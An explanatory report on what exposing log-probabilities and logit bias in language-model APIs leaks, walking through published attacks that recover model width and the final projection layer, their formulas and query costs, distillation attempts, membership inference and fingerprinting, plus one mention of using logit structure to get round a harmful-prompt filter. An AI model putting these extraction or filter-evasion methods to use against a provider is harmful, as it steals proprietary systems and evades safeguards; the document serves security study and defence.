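# What exposing output log-probabilities leaks: model extraction, distillation and membership inference

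## What log-probabilities are and how an API exposes them

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next piece. A program picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one piece at a time. Companies sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive a reply. By default the reply contains only text, but some APIs can also return the logarithms of the probabilities behind it, and some let the customer adjust the probabilities before the program picks each piece.

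Log-probabilities are useful, but they also reveal information about the model that produced them. Researchers have used them to recover part of a commercial language model's internals and to train imitations of a model. Both are forms of model extraction, which means learning a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour by querying it. Researchers have also used log-probabilities for membership inference, which means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Providers have responded to both by restricting or removing access to log-probabilities.

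### From logits to log-probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token can include a leading space, so in OpenAI's example, "time" with and without a space in front are two different tokens with different ID numbers. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can produce. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and roughly 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

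At each position the model computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. (It computes all of them from a much shorter internal vector, which turns out to matter a great deal for extraction.) A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Writing z for a token's logit and exp(z) for e to the power z, the token's probability is

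p = exp(z) / (sum of exp over all logits)

and its log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of p. This equals z minus the logarithm of that sum.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for them after the prompt "The cat is on the".

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 66.5% | −0.408 |
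| sofa | 1 | 2.718 | 24.5% | −1.408 |
| roof | 0 | 1.000 | 9.0% | −2.408 |

The third column adds up to 11.107, whose logarithm is 2.408, and each log-probability is the logit minus 2.408. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and any lower probability gives a negative value. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) points out a practical advantage of logarithms, which is that the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the model gives "roof" −2.408 and then a full stop −0.693 (a probability of one half), the two together have a log-probability of −3.101, or a probability of 4.5%.

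Adding 5 to all three logits makes them 7, 6 and 5. Every exponential grows by the same factor, about 148, and so does their sum, so the factor cancels and the probabilities do not change. Log-probabilities therefore reveal the gaps between logits but not their overall level. "Mat" is 1 above "sofa" in both columns, but the last column alone does not show whether the logits were 2, 1, 0 or 7, 6, 5. An attacker loses little, because the log-probabilities of the complete vocabulary contain everything the logits do except their overall level, which is a single number for each position.

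### Four kinds of access

An API that returns only sampled text gives the caller one draw per request, which in the example is "mat" about two times in three. To estimate the probabilities, the caller has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the results. A thousand repetitions will put the share of "roof" at 9.0%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to 0.01 points would take around eight million. A token with a one-in-a-billion chance will in practice never appear. Setting the temperature (a number by which the program divides the logits before the softmax) to zero makes counting even less informative, because the program then always picks the most likely token, "mat".

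Top-k log-probabilities make the counting unnecessary. For each token it generates, the API also returns the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at that position. With k at 2, a single query returns −0.408 for "mat" and −1.408 for "sofa". The caller can work out the probability of "roof" by subtraction, since the three probabilities must add up to one. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, subtraction with k at 5 gives only the combined probability of the other 99,995. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for an older interface, gives five as the maximum k and states that the reply always includes the log-probability of the sampled token. The reply can therefore contain a sixth log-probability when the sampled token is outside the top five, but the caller can't choose which token that is.

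Logit bias is intended to let the caller ban or favour words. The caller lists tokens with a number for each, and the API adds each number to that token's logit before sampling. In OpenAI's example, a bias of −100 on both tokens for "time" makes a model continue "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary".

The logit-bias setting returns no numbers, but a caller can use it to measure the gap between two logits from the text output alone. At temperature zero, the three-token model answers "mat". If the caller adds 1.9 to the logit of "roof", the answer is still "mat", but adding 2.1 changes it to "roof". The gap between the two logits must therefore lie between 1.9 and 2.1, and the caller can narrow that interval by repeatedly halving it.

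An API that offers logit bias and top-k log-probabilities together makes this much quicker. Let k be only 1, and add 5 to "roof". The logits are now 2, 1 and 5, "roof" comes out on top with a log-probability of −0.066 (93.6%), and the caller, who knows the bias, can undo it. If b is the bias and q the probability after it, the original probability is

p = q / (q + exp(b) × (1 − q))

which here gives 9.0%, the correct value. The same trick works for any token in the vocabulary. The cap on k then hides nothing for good; it only raises the number of queries. There is a limit on precision, since a very large bias pushes q so close to 1 that rounding destroys the information, but a caller can choose a smaller one. Before providers changed their rules, OpenAI's API accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at once, according to Carlini and colleagues.

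Scoring access lets a caller submit their own text and get back the log-probability the model gives it, rather than only seeing log-probabilities for text the model generates. For example, the caller sends "The cat is on the roof" and receives −2.408 for "roof", a word the model would have produced only one time in eleven, along with numbers for the earlier words. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* explains that the caller usually requests log-probabilities and turns on a setting called `echo`, which makes the API repeat the prompt in its reply with the log-probabilities attached. This requires a completions interface, which continues whatever text it receives, rather than a chat interface. *Create Completion*, from Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, documents a variant that repeats only the last part of the prompt and recommends it for scoring supplied text.

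Getting log-probabilities for text the model generates is different from scoring access, which returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies. The two are easy to confuse because the numbers look alike and the same parameter often switches on both. Log-probabilities of generated text are of little help to a newspaper that wants to know how probable one of its articles is under a model, unless the model happens to generate that article. *Custom Model Backend*, the manual for the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, defines separate requests: one returns generated text, while another takes a context and a continuation and returns the continuation's log-probability. Some attacks assume scoring access. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, assume an attacker who can compute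 token-level log-probabilities for any input sequence.

A caller without scoring access can still find the log-probability of each token in an existing text if the API offers top-k log-probabilities and logit bias. The caller cuts the text off before each token in turn, uses logit bias to push that token to the top of the list, and then corrects the returned log-probability for the bias. This takes at least one query per token, while scoring access takes one query for the whole text. The method works properly only if the API continues the caller's text instead of answering it as a message.

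None of these arrangements returns the full output vector in a single reply. That vector contains the logits or log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary for one prompt. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned complete logits. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can get the full vector. For example, vLLM, a program for serving such models, returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary when the caller sets the number requested to −1. Researchers can therefore test an attack on an open model, where they already know the right answer, before trying it on a closed one.

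### Ordinary uses

Most people who request log-probabilities have legitimate uses for them. OpenAI's guide uses them as confidence estimates. In its example, a model classifying headlines gave its chosen category 97% for a story about a tennis champion in an orchestra and almost 100% for two plainer stories, so a developer could send the less certain cases to a person. The guide warns that the figure measures the model's certainty, not whether it is right. Evaluators use scoring access for multiple-choice tests. In the method NVIDIA describes, they append each candidate answer to the question, add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and count the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. This works even on a model that cannot follow instructions. Developers can use logit bias to keep output within a permitted set of words. Combining several models' predictions requires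 each model's probabilities for the same candidates.

### The classifiers of 2016

The modern study of both model extraction and membership inference began in 2016 with classifiers rather than language models. A classifier takes a record, such as a shopper's purchases, and assigns it one of a fixed list of labels. At the time, Google, Amazon and others offered to train classifiers on a customer's data and host them behind an API. Along with the label, their APIs returned confidence scores, typically the probabilities of the labels.

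Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used those scores to set up equations for a model's parameters. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability p with a two-label version of softmax. The total equals the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities, so anyone who sees p can compute it. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the weights and the constant), and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. The models they tested took 41 queries on average. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service. Each copy took between 278 and 1,485 queries, cost 3 to 15 cents and agreed with the original on every input they tried.

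The obvious defence is to return only labels, without the scores. The attack still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model, but it needed up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack using only labels.

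These targets were tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters. A near-perfect copy of a neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters already took 11,125 queries. Carlini and colleagues judge that later methods for reproducing a network exactly do not scale to production language models either. The 2016 idea of treating outputs as equations still applies to these models, but not as a way to solve for the whole model.

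*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes how to use a model's confidence scores to infer whether a record was in its training data. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target, and so knows which records each was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier on the shadow models' confidence scores to distinguish records they were trained on from records they weren't, and applies it to the target's scores. With shopping records and default settings, the median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%.

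Shokri and colleagues measured how restricting a model's output affects their membership inference attack, using a model they had trained themselves. The attack was 92% accurate with all the scores, 92% with only the top three, 89% with only the top one, and 66% with only the label. Shortening the list therefore barely helped, while removing the scores weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it.

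The attack relied largely on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Google's shopping model labelled 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of unseen ones. The attack did no better than random guessing against an income classifier that was equally accurate on training and unseen records, so the 94% may not carry over to language models.

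Three questions apply to any later attack. Exactly which access did it need: plain text, top-k log-probabilities, logit bias, scoring access or some combination of these? What did the attacker learn, and with how many queries or how much money? Would removing that access have stopped the attack, or only increased the queries or money it needed, as it did for the classifiers?

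## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models

By treating outputs as equations, Carlini and colleagues (2024) found the exact width of five OpenAI models through the ordinary API. For two of them, they also recovered the weights of the last layer, apart from an ambiguity that no outsider can fully remove, at a total cost of $16. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently described the same weakness.

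The attack starts at the model's output, where the arithmetic is simplest, whereas earlier attacks on neural networks started at the input and worked forwards. A model first turns the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The projection layer then turns the hidden vector into logits using a matrix W, which has one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds up the results.

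The layers that compute the hidden vector use complicated nonlinear functions, but this last step uses only multiplication and addition. The hidden vector is also much shorter than the list of logits. In LLaMA 65B, the hidden vector has 8,192 numbers, while the list has 32,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

### Why the outputs reveal the width

A made-up model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The table gives each token's row of W and its logit after three prompts, A, B and C, whose hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

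| Token | Row of W | Logit after A | Logit after B | Logit after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| roof | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| floor | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

For instance, the logit of "floor" after prompt B is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

Suppose an attacker can see the logits but not W or the hidden vectors. In every row, the logit after C is twice the logit after B minus the logit after A. The attacker can work out the multipliers (2 and −1) from "mat" and "sofa" alone, then use them to calculate the exact logits of "roof" and "floor" after C. Four unrelated numbers would almost never fit this pattern. These do because C's hidden vector is twice B's minus A's, and W only multiplies and adds. Any pair of numbers is some mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so every possible prompt to this model produces a mixture of columns A and B.

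The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built. In the example it is 2, the width of the model. In a real model, the first h prompts normally give h independent columns and every later column is a combination of them, so the attacker sends more than h prompts and computes the rank. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank cannot exceed h. It equals h if the prompts produce h independent hidden vectors and the columns of W are also independent.

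A real model rounds its numbers, so no column is an exact combination of others. The usual remedy is the singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The three columns above have singular values of about 14.2, 3.5 and 0. If the API returned 10.01 instead of 10 for the last logit, the third value would be about 0.002, some 2,000 times smaller than the second, while the second is only four times smaller than the first. The attacker looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and takes the number of values before that drop as the width.

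Carlini and colleagues show this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, there was no drop in the singular values because the table had fewer columns than the model has dimensions. With 2,560 or 3,072 prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048. Across six open models, the method's central estimate matched the width of Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, and was one too low for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B.

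For the sixth model, GPT-2 Small, the method measured a hidden dimension of 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues collected the model's final hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that, at its default precision, they spanned only 757 dimensions. When they ran the model at higher precision, the vectors spanned all 768, but a dozen or so dimensions were far weaker than the rest. The method had correctly measured the number of dimensions that affect the output, which for this model is slightly smaller than the 768 it was designed with.

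An attacker who only wants the width, h, needs the logits of more than h tokens, and any selection of tokens will do. For a model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this cuts the work by a factor of nearly 50 compared with recovering every logit.

### From the width to the weights

The logits also contain a distorted copy of W. In the example, columns A and B alone give each token a pair of numbers:

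| Token | True row of W | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| sofa | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| roof | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| floor | (2, −1) | (0, 5) |

The recovered table contains different numbers from W, but its rows are related in the same way. In both, the row for "roof" is the sum of the rows for "mat" and "sofa", and the row for "floor" is twice the row for "mat" minus the row for "sofa". The recovered table is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the hidden vectors of prompts A and B.

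With a real model the attacker uses the singular value decomposition again, because it combines the information from all the prompts and so loses less to rounding. Let Q be the table of logits, with one column per prompt, and H the table of the corresponding hidden vectors, so that Q = WH. The decomposition writes Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the patterns. Keeping only the h large singular values and multiplying both sides by V gives

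UΣ = QV = W(HV)

The attacker can compute the left-hand side from the logits. The right-hand side is W times G, where G = HV is an unknown h × h matrix.

More queries cannot remove the ambiguity completely. Doubling every hidden vector in the toy model and halving every number in W would leave all the logits unchanged, so no outsider could distinguish the new model from the original, although their last layers would differ. Much more general changes are also undetectable, because the earlier layers of a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) contain matrices that can be altered to change the hidden vectors, and W can be altered to compensate.

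Most real models also contain normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to a standard length and so allow fewer such changes. Carlini and colleagues prove that rotations and reflections still go undetected, because they preserve length. In principle an attacker could narrow the ambiguity to these changes, leaving about h²/2 numbers undetermined, but Carlini and colleagues have an efficient method only for the version with h² unknowns. For a model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000, G has about 4.2 million entries and W has 205 million, so the logits leave about 2% of W's degrees of freedom undetermined.

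They also suggest a way to resolve the ambiguity. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so every entry of the true W must come from a small set of values. Almost any wrong G would give entries outside that set, so an attacker could search for the G that keeps every entry inside it. In general, this search problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, though particular cases can be easier.

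To check the recovered matrices, Carlini and colleagues used each open model's true W to find the best-fitting G, then measured the remaining difference. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model. The fitting cannot explain such close agreement, because each column of W provides tens of thousands of equations for only h unknowns. A real attacker would not have the true weights, so they could not do this fitting and would be left with the distorted version.

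### Rebuilding the logits from five log-probabilities

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can see the logits of thousands of tokens for each prompt. OpenAI's API returned only the top five log-probabilities, so the attacker had to rebuild the rest with logit bias.

The method compares every token with a reference token R, which is the most likely token for the prompt. Call the two original logits z_R and z_i, where i is the token the attacker wants to measure. The attacker adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the top five, and reads off the log-probabilities y_R and y_i. If S is the sum of all the exponentials after the bias, then

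y_R = z_R − log S

y_i = z_i + B − log S

The attacker doesn't know S, which changes with every new choice of biased tokens. But it is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B. Moving B to the other side gives

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Suppose B is 10, and the API returns −3.00 for R and −0.09 for token i. The gap between the original logits is −3.00 + 0.09 + 10 = 7.09, so without the bias R is about 1,200 times as likely as token i. (Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −B in place of +B. With that sign the example would give −12.91, which would make token i more likely than the most likely token.)

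The attacker can measure four tokens' logits relative to R in one query by giving all four the same bias, since the API returns five log-probabilities, including the one for R. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. These relative logits are enough for the rank argument, because subtracting R's logit from all the others gives the outputs of a slightly different W, and each column still depends on the same h hidden numbers.

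Carlini and colleagues also developed a method that recovers five logits per query instead of four by solving a small system of equations, but it worked less well in practice. The reference-token method recovered logits to about 23 bits of precision, or nearly seven decimal digits, using a quarter of a query per logit. The five-logit method gave 11.5 bits and needed 0.64 queries per logit, because rounding errors build up in the equations and force the attacker to repeat queries.

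Carlini and colleagues made the reference-token method cheaper by collecting logits at many positions in each query. OpenAI had removed the scoring access that would have allowed this directly, so they instead gave one token a very large bias, which made the model generate it repeatedly, and four others a slightly smaller bias, so that those four always ranked second to fifth. Each repetition extends the text by one token and so counts as a new prompt, with four new logits. Longer outputs reduce the cost per logit because the API for gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query. A query that generates one token uses nine tokens for four logits, while one that generates a hundred uses 108 tokens for 400 logits, about an eighth as many tokens per logit.

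Returning only the top log-probability would not have been enough to stop the attack. Even if the API also restricted the bias to 0 or −1, the attacker could lower a token's logit by 1 and watch the top token's log-probability rise slightly. If y is the top token's log-probability before the change and y′ after it, the other token's probability is

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

In the three-token model from the previous section, a bias of −1 on "roof" raises the log-probability of "mat" from −0.408 to −0.349, which gives the correct probability of about 9% for "roof". The method is imprecise because the same bias on a token with a probability of one in a million raises the top log-probability by only 0.0000006, and it recovered about 6 bits of precision on average. It also takes one query per logit, four times as many as the reference-token method. Carlini and colleagues later recovered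 logits without any log-probabilities, using only logit bias, but this took more queries.

### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues targeted five models that OpenAI was selling on 1 January 2024, because these were the only production models they had obtained advance permission to attack. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they recovered for all five were correct.

| Model | Width | Queries to find width | Cost to find width | Cost of full layer |
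|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues extracted the full layers of only ada and babbage. They write in one sentence that the full-layer attack worked on all five models, but their results table lists it as not carried out on the other three, to keep those models' weights secure, and their abstract mentions only ada and babbage. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, again after they had fitted the best G using the real weights.

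The logits can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two formulas usually used to normalise the hidden vector just before the projection layer. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's average from each entry, which removes one dimension, and then normally adds a constant vector that restores it. If the attacker subtracts the average output from every column of logits, the constant cancels, and the measured width of a model with LayerNorm falls by one. The data for ada and babbage showed this drop. Carlini and colleagues had already deleted the log-probabilities for the gpt-3.5-turbo models for security reasons, so they could not test those models.

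The researchers told every provider they knew to be vulnerable before publishing, and warned several others in case a variant of the attack worked on their services. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. By then OpenAI had retired ada, babbage and babbage-002, so everyone involved considered it harmless to publish those models' widths. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed.

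The width is a useful but inconclusive clue to a model's size. Wider models tend to have more parameters, but the width doesn't directly reveal the number of layers. The last layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, this projection layer has 262 million entries, about 0.4% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the weights they recovered.

Carlini and colleagues recovered no layer except the last, and what they recovered cannot generate text. An attacker who has the distorted W can compute a distorted version of a prompt's hidden vector from its logits, but has to query the API for every new prompt because the layers that compute hidden vectors remain unknown. Those layers are nonlinear, so the rank argument does not apply to them, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

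### Attempts to get further

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) try to reach the inner layers directly. They target the feed-forward block, which is part of every transformer layer and holds a large share of the parameters. The block multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a smooth nonlinear function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix. How the output curves as the input changes depends on the rows of the first matrix, so Hasan and Vassilev measure this curvature by making small changes to the input, and then solve for the direction of each row.

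On small image-recognition transformers, the method needed 8,193 queries. The directions it recovered had an average alignment of 0.92 or 0.94 with the true ones (1 would be perfect), depending on the type of curve. After the block's remaining parameters were fitted and the copy was put back into the original model, the model made the same prediction as before more than 92% of the time.

This attack gets past the last layer, but it needs access that no text API gives. The attacker has to choose the exact vector that enters the block and read the exact vector that leaves it. A customer of a language-model API chooses tokens, which pass through all the earlier layers first, and sees only the model's final output. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker could get this access when a company splits a model between machines and one block can be called separately. The attacker must also know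 the block's architecture in advance. The result is more relevant to the security of such split systems than to log-probabilities.

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recover the projection layer, freeze it inside a new model and train the remaining layers to imitate the target's outputs. They tested this on distilGPT-2, an open model with about 81 million parameters. They report that a copy with the same number of layers matched the target's internal representations with a similarity of 97.6%, and that its perplexity was 7.3% higher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means the model did as well as if it had guessed evenly among 100 tokens.

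Their other numbers make the claim of a faithful copy hard to accept. The target's perplexity was 1,826, which means it predicted the test text very poorly, and coming within 7% of that score is not difficult. The similarity figure was 97.3% for a copy with four layers and 97.6% for one with eight, so it hardly distinguishes between copies. They also report a KL divergence of 15.66 between the target and the copy. KL divergence measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. If this figure is an average per token, the copy typically gave the target's choices a probability millions of times lower than the target did.

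Gharami and colleagues don't report a comparison with a copy trained without the recovered layer, so we can't tell from their experiment whether stealing the layer helped. They also assume an API that returns more logits per reply than the model's width. For a model the size of ada, the API would have to return at least 1,025 logits, but OpenAI's returned five log-probabilities. An attacker could rebuild the missing logits with logit bias, where the API still allows it, but would need many more queries than the 10,000 they allow.

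A more promising line of work extends the rank argument from single tokens to longer stretches of text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build a much larger table. Each row is an opening text, and each column is a possible continuation paired with a candidate next token. The entry is that token's logit after the model has read the opening and the continuation. The projection layer guarantees a low rank only when the continuation is empty. With longer continuations, the opening's influence passes through all the model's nonlinear layers, so there is no obvious reason for the rows to still be combinations of one another.

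They tested five open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and found that the rows are approximately combinations of a small number of patterns. The singular values shrank steadily, without the sudden drop that appears at the width of a model, so an attacker cannot read off an exact number of patterns. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B, the nth singular value was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.536, which would make the hundredth about a twelfth of the first. The exponent is still important, because above 0.5 a fixed number of patterns can approximate the table to a given accuracy however large the table grows. An untrained OLMo-1B had an exponent of only 0.374, so the model acquires this structure through training.

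Golowich and colleagues used the structure to continue a target prompt from the model's outputs on unrelated prompts. They first expressed the target prompt as a weighted mixture of the unrelated ones. At each step they appended the text generated so far to every unrelated prompt, mixed the resulting logits with the same weights and sampled the next token. Over 15 tokens, the results were closer to OLMo-1B's real behaviour than those of an earlier training checkpoint. When the unrelated prompts were random tokens, the method worked less well but still beat the checkpoint. They point out that this might let someone get round a filter that blocks harmful prompts. However, to find the weights they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by other continuations, which a filter could also block. They expect a different model could supply the weights, but they did not test this.

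Golowich and colleagues also prove that if the large table has exactly low rank, and an attacker can see the logits after any text, an algorithm can learn a model that produces nearly the same distribution of text. This copy is a simpler kind of network and does not contain the original's weights. The number of queries grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the rank, the vocabulary, the length of the text and the accuracy required. The queries could still cost far more than anyone could pay, and the researchers do not estimate the cost for a commercial model.

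Real models are only approximately low rank, and Golowich and colleagues left the approximate case as an open question. A later paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), studies how to learn from models with this structure. This approach is the most serious route so far from output probabilities to a whole working copy, but the evidence for it consists of theorems and measurements on small open models. It also needs the full output vector for each text it queries, so an attacker who gets only five log-probabilities at a time would need extra queries to rebuild each vector.

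*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the width attack to APIs where the caller can't set a logit bias and sees only the log-probability of the token the model generates. Its method, NightVision, samples repeatedly from each of many prompts until the same large set of tokens has appeared at least once for every prompt. The log-probabilities of those tokens form a table whose singular values again indicate the width. The set has to contain more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the method uses prompts made of odd mixtures of scripts and symbols, which lead the model to spread its probability over many tokens. The paper then estimates the number of layers and the total number of parameters from the time the model takes to produce its first token.

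The estimates are much rougher than those of 2024. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues paid $1 to find the exact width of ada.

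## The output space of gpt-3.5-turbo as a fingerprint

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta exploited the same weakness as Carlini and colleagues but treated it largely as a benefit. They used it to estimate the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and to identify which model had produced a given output. They suggested that providers might choose to leave the access open because it lets customers check which model they are paying for.

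### The model's image

The researchers call the set of outputs a model can produce its image, in the mathematical sense. For a model of width h, any h linearly independent full output vectors are enough to describe the image, since every other output is a weighted sum of them.

Once a caller knows the image, they need far fewer logits to work out each new output. In the four-token model from the previous section, the logits of "mat" and "sofa" after prompt C were enough to calculate those of "roof" and "floor".

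A real API returns log-probabilities, which don't reveal the overall level of the logits, so the caller has to measure one extra token as a reference. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the caller measures 4,097 tokens and calculates the other 96,000 or so.

### What a full output costs

The paper estimates how many calls it takes to get one full output vector and how much it would cost to collect the 4,096 vectors that describe the image. It assumes an API like gpt-3.5-turbo's, which returns five log-probabilities per reply.

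| Method | Calls per full output | Cost of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias without log-probabilities | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Five biased tokens per call | 20,000 | $410 |
| Four biased tokens and a reference token | 25,000 | $512 |
| Three biased tokens, with an API that varies its answers | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Image already known | 800 | – |

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that works without log-probabilities, which measures each token by a binary search with logit bias. The figure of 800,000 queries per output seems too low. It allows eight queries per token, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the largest bias (100) and the required precision (0.000001). But each query only halves the range, so reaching that precision takes about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million per output. At the paper's prices, which work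 out at about $5 per million calls, the image would cost roughly $54,000.

Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, extends the correction for logit bias from one token to several at once. If b is the bias, q a token's probability after it and Q the sum of the biased tokens' new probabilities, the original probability is

p = q / (exp(b) × (1 − Q) + Q)

When the bias is large, rounding causes the same trouble as it does for one token. The method with 25,000 calls avoids this by using a reference token, as Carlini and colleagues did.

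Another problem was that OpenAI's API gave slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests. The researchers treated the API as several copies of the model, with each request going to one at random. If a caller leaves the two most likely tokens unbiased, the gap between their log-probabilities stays the same for each copy, so the caller can tell which one answered. That leaves only three tokens to measure per call, and with four copies the caller needs four times as many calls.

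The figure of 800 is 4,096 divided by five, so it applies to the fastest method and an API that always gives the same answer. With four varying copies, the figure would be about 5,500. The caller also has to collect the image first, which takes at least 82 million calls. That is only worthwhile for someone who needs more than 4,096 full outputs, although one person could collect the image and publish it for everyone else.

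### The width of gpt-3.5-turbo

Between 1 and 19 February 2024, the researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. On open models from the Pythia family, with widths from 512 to 1,024, the drop had come exactly at the model's width.

They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096. They argued that widths are traditionally powers of two, and that any output corrupted by a fault in their code or OpenAI's would raise the measurement. For the guess to be right, about 500 of the 6,000 outputs, or one in twelve, would have to be corrupt. They offered this only as a possibility.

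The argument from powers of two is weak. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is three times 512 and not a power of two. A width of 4,608, or nine times 512, would also fall within the range measured for gpt-3.5-turbo. The measurement therefore supports an upper limit of about 4,650, but not 4,096 in particular.

The paper then guesses that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about that many. This guess is even weaker than the first, because it assumes that the first is right and that OpenAI chose a typical number of layers, which the image does not reveal. The number of parameters in a standard layer grows with the square of the width, so a width of 4,608 would by itself add about 27%. The guess also covers only active parameters. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token (mixture of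 experts), and the total could then be far higher.

### Identifying a model and detecting updates

To test whether a model produced an output, a checker finds the mixture of the model's known outputs that is closest to it. If the model did produce the output, the difference between the two is almost zero. In the four-token model, the logits after prompt C (5, 0, 5 and 10) match a mixture exactly, while no prompt could give 5, 0, 5 and 11. The checker needs the full output vector but not the prompt.

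The researchers tried this on Pythia 70M, whose developers published many checkpoints (copies saved during training). An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted the image of that checkpoint, but not the images of the checkpoints saved just before and after it or of any other Pythia model they tried.

An auditor could use the test to catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, even if the company disguises the model with a hidden prompt (instructions placed before the customer's text). A match would be strong evidence that the company is using the model, but a mismatch would prove little because even slight fine-tuning changes the image.

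*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* also proposes reading the type of update from what has changed:

| Change in the outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Different logits, image changed by a low-rank amount | LoRA update |
| Different logits, different image | Full fine-tuning |

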